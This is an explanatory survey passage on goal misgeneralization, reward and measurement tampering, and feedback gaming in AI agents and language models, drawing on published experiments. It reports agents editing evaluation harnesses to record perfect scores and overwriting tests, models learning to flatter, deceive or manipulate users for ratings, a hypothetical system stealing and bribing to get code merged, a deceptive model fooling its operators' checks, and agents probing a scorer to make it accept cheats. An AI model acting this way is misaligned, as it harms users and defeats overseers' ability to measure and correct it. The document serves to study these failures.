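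*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a large, mostly harmless edit with two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. The paper classifies such edits by what the affected code does, such as evaluating or recording, and by which of seven obligations the edit violates. One obligation is that a record must match what it is supposed to represent. According to Everitt and colleagues, someone has to state conditions of this kind before anyone can identify tampering.

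Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can find these edits. They had one model insert tampering into real harness changes, with each case paired with a harmless edit at the same place. GPT 5.6 Luna classified 89.6% of the samples correctly. When it had to find the tampering for itself, it found 74.9% of the cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A small model they trained for the task found 83.4% of the cases but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so its reports would be almost useless.

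They then used GPT 5.6 Luna to audit the published records of five self-improving systems. It flagged tampering in 18.3% of iterations for AFlow, 29.6% for ScientistOne, 63.1% for DGM, 73.6% for HyperAgents and 84.6% for ADAS. The flagged tampering often persisted in the line of versions that led to the best agent.

These rates come from a model's judgments, and the real edits had no verified labels. One iteration can contain many edits, and the auditor can raise a false alarm on each. The definition also deliberately ignores intent and whether the edit improved the score, so an ordinary bug that stores a result under the wrong version could count. On the test samples, the auditor correctly identified the violated obligation only about half the time, so its reports are better evidence that an edit needs checking than of what went wrong.

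## Goal misgeneralization

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct, because the same rewards can fit more than one goal. A model that rewrites its own tests, by contrast, receives rewards it hasn't earned.

### Two goals that fit the same choices

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features (the price, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night) and picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1 for price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive flights and night flights.

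| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First list: price 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| First list: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First list: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second list: price 8, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Second list: price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second list: price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

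Both sets of weights predict both choices, so the assistant has a perfect record. Suppose the next list has two non-stop flights, a day flight at price 3 and a night flight at price 9. Alice's weights give them scores of −3 and −12, while the assistant's give 3 and 11, so it books the night flight, which she would like less. This list is a distinguishing situation. Even a thousand more lists like the first two would not have shown that the weights differ.

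Misgeneralization is possible when two models score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Because the training score can't determine which one a learner ends up with, the result depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the learner's parameters, and on its *inductive biases*, meaning its tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well.

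### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure by two conditions. In a new environment, the policy gets low reward, and it acts in a goal-directed way. To make the second condition precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. One explanation is that the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it is a device d, which follows a rule without optimizing anything:

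p_agent(τ) = the sum over all R of P(τ given R) × the prior probability of R

p_device(τ) = the sum over all d of P(τ given d) × the prior probability of d

The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid. A policy that went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. Goal-directedness therefore distinguishes the policy that lost its competence from the other two, and reward distinguishes those two from each other.

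Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of a model's behaviour and capabilities. A model's behaviour is *consistent with* a goal in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't use priors or reward functions, and it doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

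The two definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. For example, a game agent may be meant to collect a coin that is now behind a locked door. If the agent has never learned to open doors and instead runs skilfully to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent is goal-directed and gets low reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the agent couldn't have collected the coin anyway. Only Shah and colleagues' definition covers systems trained without reinforcement learning.

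### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues ran their best-known experiment in CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers moved it to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

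They also found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that randomizing more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

Both teams tested whether the original agent pursued the coin at all by comparing its results with those when the coin is invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that can't see coins would. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward, which suggests that their agent collected coins only by bumping into them.

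"Run to the end" could mean either moving right or reaching the wall. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues used a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its goal seems to have been to move right. The agent also had a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct rewards.

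Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or come up more often. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

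### What the shift does

The shift exposes a wrong goal that the agent had already learned in training. Moving the coin changes the level but not the agent's parameters, so the agent would also have run past the coin if someone had moved it at the end of training.

The reward process can work correctly throughout. In CoinRun, the program still gives 10 points for the coin and none for the wall, and the agent can't alter the program. As Langosco and colleagues point out, the unintended behaviour therefore scores poorly, whereas it would score well under a badly specified reward.

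Any feature of the world that stays fixed during training can hide a wrong goal in this way. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant by telling her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. The pandemic is an exogenous shift that exposes a goal the assistant had already learned in training.

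### The anti-expert

The agent that visits coloured spheres with a partner can observe that it is making mistakes, because it receives its past reward as an input. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. The correct order is random in each episode. In training, its expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to remember the route as well as follow the partner. It never received a reward for following, although training included a side task of predicting the partner's position.

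Shah and colleagues also paired the agent with an *anti-expert*, a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order. They wanted the agent to stop following and explore after its first loss, but it kept following. A likely reason is that the partner in training was never wrong, so the agent had no chance to learn that a loss is evidence against the partner.

The same agent got stuck near the top of the map when its view was turned upside down, which is a loss of competence and not goal misgeneralization. One could object that the agent is competent at staying there, since every policy is optimal for some reward function. Goal-directedness therefore means little without a restriction on which goals count. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task, and Langosco and colleagues rely on their prior over reward functions. Both restrictions involve a judgment about which goals are plausible.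 Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define and that their calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

### Which goal an agent learns

When feedback fits several goals, it would help to know in advance which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve trained to reach a single object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The other 96 trained on one such object and then on a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs.

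Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so it might have chosen erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(the agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An object whose score is higher by 1 should then win about 73% of the time. With scores fitted to some of the pairs, this formula correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences that they had not been trained to have.

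Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one maze, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A general rule about which feature has more influence therefore looks unreliable.

Training history mattered too. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then black crosses may come to value crosses and hardly value black. Reversing the order of training could significantly change the result, so knowing the latest rewards isn't enough to predict an agent's goal. Brown and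 Young built a simple model that predicts the preferences from the whole training history, but they have tested it only in these mazes.

### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without further training. They gave it ten example conversations in which it evaluated an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by first asking the user for their values. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour and all ten examples were consistent with the goal of asking at least one question.

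A language model can also learn the position of an answer instead of its content. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, a model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The feedback was correct for every question, but the model learned to pursue the position. Option A played much the same role as the end of the level in CoinRun. The paper also describes a 2023 experiment in which the answer was A in every example in a prompt. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models produced reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern.

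Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They labelled each question in a set either "A" or "B" and taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding each correct answer.

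After training on questions labelled A, the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on those labelled B, although the two sets contained identical questions. Training on B had the opposite effect. This kind of training increases the share of responses that come from characters whose average reward is above the average for the whole mixture of characters, and reduces the share from the rest. The model had never learned a character that answered every question, though such a character would have received as much reward as Alice.

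In another version of the experiment, each character answered the other's questions with the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, and the same pattern appeared. This behavior is more like a goal than refusal is, because it takes some knowledge of the correct answer. Barzdukas and colleagues don't claim that their models closely resemble natural failures, but the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can destroy performance on the same questions under another label if the model already tends to treat the labels differently.

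*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave well beyond that subject. Both are forms of unintended generalization. But when the fine-tuning data consist of harmful advice, the feedback favours bad behaviour, which violates goal misgeneralization's condition that the feedback was correct.

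None of this evidence shows how common goal misgeneralization is in ordinary use. Shah and colleagues say the same about their own examples, because they designed many of them to produce the failure.

### Diverse training

The simplest remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and the unintended one lead to different behavior. Other kinds of variety are not enough. CoinRun generated endless different levels, but the agents still learned to run right because the coin's position never varied. Shah and colleagues mention a proposal to train the sphere-visiting agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns which ones to follow.

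The share of atypical training levels needed also varies by environment. In CoinRun, 2% helped a lot. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training produced a corner-seeking mouse until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a version where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough to have the cheese away from the dish in about 1% of levels.

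Designers also have to anticipate the relevant variation, and few people training a scheduler in 2018 would have included a pandemic. A system that can recognize its training situations causes a further problem. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that was given six kinds of labelled task and learned to refuse whichever three kinds they left out of training. In another model, where the labels were years, training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. Continually retraining such a model on recent tasks would therefore not improve its performance on the next year's tasks.

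Shah and colleagues describe the worst case of goal misgeneralization as a system that pursues an undesired goal and knows its operators may shut it down if it misbehaves. Such a system would act exactly like the intended one throughout training. They suggest examining the model's internal computation as well as its outputs, but note that a deceptive model might learn to fool this check too.

### Keeping several hypotheses

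A system could keep every goal that fits its training data, rather than just one, and ask a person when those goals favour different choices. If the flight assistant kept both sets of weights, it would ask Alice, because the two sets favour different non-stop flights.

The assistant might also ask too often. The two sets of weights would also rank two non-stop day flights at prices 3 and 4 differently, so the assistant would ask whether she wants to pay more for the same thing. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring unanimous agreement can make a system too cautious. The alternative is to weight the hypotheses by plausibility, but the result may then depend heavily on how plausible each hypothesis is assumed to be at the start.

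Researchers often approximate the set of hypotheses with an *ensemble*, several models trained separately. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization across different random seeds, so the CoinRun agents in an ensemble would probably all choose to run past the coin, and the ensemble would never ask for help. Other researchers have studied agents that detect unfamiliar situations directly and can accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action.

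### Minimax-regret training

Ordinary training tries to maximize the average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* changes how training selects levels. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the best average return any policy could get there, minus the return this policy gets.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 1 point in each of those levels, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. If training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may accept this mouse. In deployment, the cheese might nearly always be somewhere else, and the mouse could lose almost all of the available return. The paper proves that such a policy can exist whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the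 tolerance, but it doesn't prove that training will find one.

*Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, so it keeps placing the corner-seeking mouse in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. A policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum is also within 0.02 of the best return for any mix of levels in the space. This guarantee assumes the policy can observe the whole level, though a slightly modified version holds when it can't.

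The experiments used approximate adversaries. In the corner maze, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method worked and ordinary training failed. The best method could edit levels and had access to the true maximum return of each one. It worked well in all three environments even when 0.001% of the underlying levels were distinguishing.

The methods failed in several conditions:

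- If distinguishing levels were too rare, the adversary seldom found any to repeat. If there were none, it could succeed only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.
- A realistic adversary doesn't know the maximum return, so it uses the best return the agent has ever achieved on that level. If three chests can be opened but the agent has only ever opened one, the level appears to have no regret. In the game with keys and chests, this made the level-editing method do worse than ordinary training.
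- The method also assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward there is reliable.

### How low is low reward?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value either, although they show the results of a random policy in two of their examples. The minimax-regret paper measures how far a policy's return is from the best possible return. This measure is precise, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful policy from a useful one that could be better.

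Marklund and colleagues propose two reference points. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, this could mean replacing a carefully built city with random blocks. They call performance V *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

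V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In the small worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at about 3.9 or below.

Comparing each agent with having no agent separates two standard examples of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past most coins still hits a few, which is better than the zero coins collected without an agent. The agent that follows the anti-expert scores well below zero, so not running it would have been better. By this standard, only the second agent does harm.

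### Where misspecification ends

Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* questions the usual test for distinguishing reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization. When a competent policy behaves badly in a new environment, the test attributes the failure to misspecification if the original reward function scores the behavior highly, and to goal misgeneralization if it scores the behavior poorly. Ngo argues that this works when the environments are similar or the reward is fairly general, but that after a large shift there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, and the classification depends on which one people choose.

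In the maze experiment, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, then chose a yellow gem over a red line in the test. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to reach lines. If it was meant to reach yellow objects, it chose correctly. CoinRun doesn't have this ambiguity, because moving the coin to the middle of a level doesn't change what the agent was meant to collect.

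The difficulty is greater when the reward function is itself a trained model. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people want, notes that a learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values to situations outside its training data. These values may not reflect anyone's intention.

In reply, Ngo classifies failures by their cause. The rewards an agent received in training are fixed, however one would extend them to new situations. A failure is misspecification if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible for the bad behaviour, and misgeneralization if inductive biases were. One could measure the rewards' contribution by how much they would have to change to prevent the failure. By this standard, CoinRun is still misgeneralization, because all of its rewards were correct. Adding randomly placed coins changes the training situations but not the rule for rewarding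 them.

Telling goal misgeneralization apart from faulty feedback requires good records of training. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training contained few harmful questions, the goal "be informative" fitted the feedback and then misgeneralized. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself rewarded the behaviour. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

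The causal test also gives only a difference of degree, because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does. And the boundary moves as methods improve. If designers learn to reward a model for its internal activity as well as its actions, they could describe more failures as failures to give the right reward.

Ngo puts tampering in its own category. An agent that tampers can get a high reward for behaviour that the untampered function would have scored very low, so neither of the other labels quite fits. He also expects tampering to play little part in how agents acquire bad goals, since it is complex enough that only an agent with bad goals would try it. In Wu and Tang's training runs, small models tried to overwrite their tests from the first step, which is evidence against his view where tampering is easy.

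## Cases that fit more than one description

A misgeneralized goal shows only in situations where it leads to different behavior than the intended goal would, and sometimes the agent creates such a situation itself. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this in Monster Gridworld, a game played on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple is worth 1 point, and an agent that runs into a monster without a shield loses 1 point. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points, so the best strategy is to collect them while monsters remain and then concentrate on apples.

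Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and then let them play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, and they picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The agents trained on 25-step episodes still picked up some apples, so their goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended one.

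This case is both self-induced shift and goal misgeneralization, because the agent caused the shift by destroying the monsters, and the shift exposed a goal that correct rewards had failed to rule out. If a timer had removed the monsters instead, the shift would be exogenous, but the agent would presumably still collect useless shields. The failure also doesn't depend on any hidden incentive to clear the grid, because it would look the same if the agent had destroyed the monsters by accident. The case would not be goal misgeneralization if the agent had wandered aimlessly once the monsters were gone, since it would have lost its competence, or if the game had given points for shields by mistake, since the fault would then lie in the reward.

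### An agent that runs out of trees

In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, the agent never stops learning and nobody resets its environment. It starts with ten trees on a 10-by-10 grid and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. When n trees are left, the chance that a new one appears is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11,

with a minimum of one in a million. If this chance applies at every step, a new tree appears about every 3.5 steps when nine are standing and about every 12 steps when one is. When none are left, the average wait is a million steps.

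At first the agent moves randomly and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees and chopping faster always increases its reward. Its reward rises as it improves, until it has felled every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid that it learns from. It then gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone when only one to three remain, and the trees grow back. By the end it mostly chops when at least seven are standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

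If we count everything the agent experienced up to its first peak in reward as training data, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fit that data. As the agent became more skilled, it made trees scarce, and the two goals call for different behavior when trees are scarce. The agent had no incentive to cause this shift, because the shift destroyed its future reward. A news site does have an incentive to lose its unpredictable readers, because its click rate rises when they leave.

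The agent may simply not have learned how trees grow back, which would make this a lack of capability. Shah and colleagues count chopping at a given speed among this agent's capabilities. The long delay before it learned restraint is only weak evidence that it needed more than the little tuning their definition allows, because an agent with no trees can't learn much about managing them. The classification also depends on the time horizon the designers chose. If the discount factor were so low that only the next few steps mattered, felling everything could be the best policy, and the fault would lie in the specification.

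### Users who supply both inputs and reward

On many services, the same person writes the messages a system receives and rates its replies. If the system changes what that person wants, it changes its future inputs, which is self-induced distribution shift. It also changes the process that scores its replies, which may be reward tampering.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth, and the updated model held the next round of conversations. Harmful behaviour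 emerged within a few rounds in all four settings, but the settings don't all fit the same label.

| Setting | What the model learned | Why the rating was high | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users want approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | The user already wanted approval | Specification gaming |
| Users ask political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | The user already held the view | Specification gaming |
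| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking | The user couldn't see the error | Input tampering, if the designers assumed users would know the outcome |
| Users wonder whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks | The user tried it and enjoyed it | Self-induced shift, and possibly feedback tampering |

Williams and colleagues call all of this *feedback gaming*. They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as those to a user's values, though they accept that the mathematics would allow either description. They note that a system's drive to influence its raters can also be seen as feedback tampering, auto-induced distributional shift or measurement tampering.

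Their experiment couldn't produce a lasting change in its users, because each conversation had only one or two turns and began with a user whose background and opening message the researchers had generated in advance. The model could affect how a conversation continued, but not which users appeared in the next round. On a real service, a user whose habit the model encouraged may come back wanting more encouragement.

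Williams and colleagues also varied how many users were susceptible. In the setting with harmful habits, the model learned to identify the users who would reward encouragement even when they made up only 2% of users, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this without an obvious sign of vulnerability, as in one version where the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue.

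When the model can't tell users apart, a harmful reply is a gamble. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, the reply raises the expected rating only if

p × (gain with a susceptible user) > (1 − p) × (loss with any other user).

If harmful behavior gains the model 3 rating points with a susceptible user and loses it 4 with anyone else, it raises the expected rating only when p, the probability that the user is susceptible, is above 4/7, or about 57%. In a version of the experiment where both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to infer p from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of the others.

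The researchers tried to prevent this by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. This behaviour is closer to a different row of the table because it changes the user's mind rather than only creating a false belief, although users' ratings alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

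These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it does. The booking tool failed every time, and the experiments were designed so that harmful activities led to better ratings. The models were also small by later standards, with at most 27 billion parameters.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

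That explanation doesn't require users to have changed. If people already tended to approve of agreeable answers, their ratings accurately recorded their reactions but were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, which is specification gaming. It would also be self-induced shift if the flattery had led people to ask for different things or to rate the same answers more generously, but a flawed signal doesn't show that either happened.

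### Which preferences should count

When a system changes what someone wants, this counts as tampering only if the influence was inappropriate, and the person may judge that differently before and after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the system.

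They define influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. A system influences someone's reward function if it changes the probabilities of the different ways that function could develop, relative to inaction. This applies the causal test for self-induced shift to preferences. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. Both definitions apply whether the influence is good or bad.

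In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but the first showing makes him a believer, and he then rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

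Scoring by Bob's final preferences makes this worse. Converting him then raises the score even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob approves of having been converted. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one and would try to restore his belief if he lost it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

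| Objective | How it scores what happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | By their preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial | By their preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had under inaction | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
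| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but only for policies that leave their course unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | By current preferences, one step at a time | Still allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designers choose | Someone has to decide which set is right |
| Unambiguously desirable | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rank the policy below inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

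Like the agent that ignores future changes to its reward function, a system that serves a person's initial preferences doesn't try to change them, but it can still change the person as a side effect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to become a poet, then keeps him writing after he comes to dislike it.

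The numbers in Bob's case don't show whether the influence was legitimate, because they would be the same if the system gave him piano lessons that he hated at first and then loved. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their examples in general, since a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. Everitt and colleagues relied on designers to identify the reward process, but that isn't enough with human users, because designers can declare that a user's preferences are part of the reward process and still disagree about which ways of changing them are inappropriate.

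The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. Their argument seems right for the question of which preferences ought to count, but it doesn't show how often real users would face a conflict as stark as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

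### A wrong goal that leads to tampering

An agent can also tamper because of a goal it learned from correct feedback. Shah and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI system to write *pull requests* (proposed changes to software). Programmers compare pairs of these proposals, and their choices train a model that supplies the reward. When a proposal is good enough, someone clicks "merge" to add it to the software. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge". As long as writing useful code is the best way it has found to do this, it behaves as the company intended.

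The system has internet access, and over time it learns much about the world and its own position in it. It then finds a more effective plan and carries it out, breaking into other computers, stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to merge its proposals, whatever they contain. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible in its details, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

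In this case, the system's knowledge of what it could do changed, while the software, the programmers and the merge button could all have stayed the same until it acted. The case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the programmers' earlier comparisons were correct. If they had often preferred code that only looked good, the training feedback would have been part of the cause.

Whether the bribery is reward tampering depends on how the company trains the system. In the story, the reward comes from comparisons between proposals, and the merge button is a separate step. Bribing people to click it corrupts the company's approval process, but it affects the reward process only if the company also trains on merges or the same people keep making the comparisons. If training has finished, there is no reward to tamper with, and the system is pursuing clicks for their own sake. If training continues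 and the bribed approvals enter the data, the system has also caused a self-induced shift.

Here the wrong goal leads to the tampering, as Ngo expects, whereas Wu and Tang's models learned to tamper directly from the rewards. An investigator who found either system might see the same kind of interference and would need the training records to know which had happened.

A real incident raises the same question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, amid efforts to make it accept cheats.

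An apparent motive to fool a scorer doesn't determine which description applies. The behaviour is attempted reward tampering if the score is used as a reward. If researchers only read the score, the agents are interfering with a measurement, which may be just as serious but gives them no reward. For the behaviour to be goal misgeneralization, the agents' earlier training must have rewarded only honest solutions. If that training sometimes rewarded successful cheating, the feedback was wrong and directly encouraged the behaviour.

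### Agents that learn from their own record

A deployed agent can change its behaviour even if nobody updates its parameters. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents whose prompts contained a record of earlier choices and the resulting rewards. The title is their term for a process in which this experience overrides what the agent learned in training.

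In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, which reduced their reward by 0.2, or with a coding tool, which reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If an agent can solve an easy problem either way, it nets 1.0 by reasoning directly and 0.5 by using the tool. On a hard problem, the tool gives a higher expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

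Han and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool where appropriate. One version learned from pairs of better and worse responses (DPO), and another by reinforcement learning (GRPO). The agents then worked through up to five easy problems before the researchers tested them on hard ones.

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems | Tool use, after five | Accuracy on hard problems, no easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems, after five |
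|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Tool use clearly fell in the three Qwen models. The accuracy figures are noisier. For example, the DPO version scored 43.3% after two easy problems and 52.2% after three. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would give each accuracy figure a standard error of about 4 points. The drop for the original Qwen3-4B could therefore be due to chance. The drops of 13 and 14 points for the two trained versions are less likely to be.

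The answers to the four questions are mixed. The researchers chose the run of easy problems, which would have been the same whatever the agent did, so that part of the shift was exogenous. The record in the prompt was partly self-induced, because a different choice by the agent would have left a different record. The rewards correctly favoured direct reasoning on easy problems, but a record of only easy problems couldn't show whether to avoid the tool always or only when the problem is easy. This looks like goal misgeneralization if the record counts as training data. However, a loss of competence would be the better description if a record of the same length that included hard problems did just as much damage.

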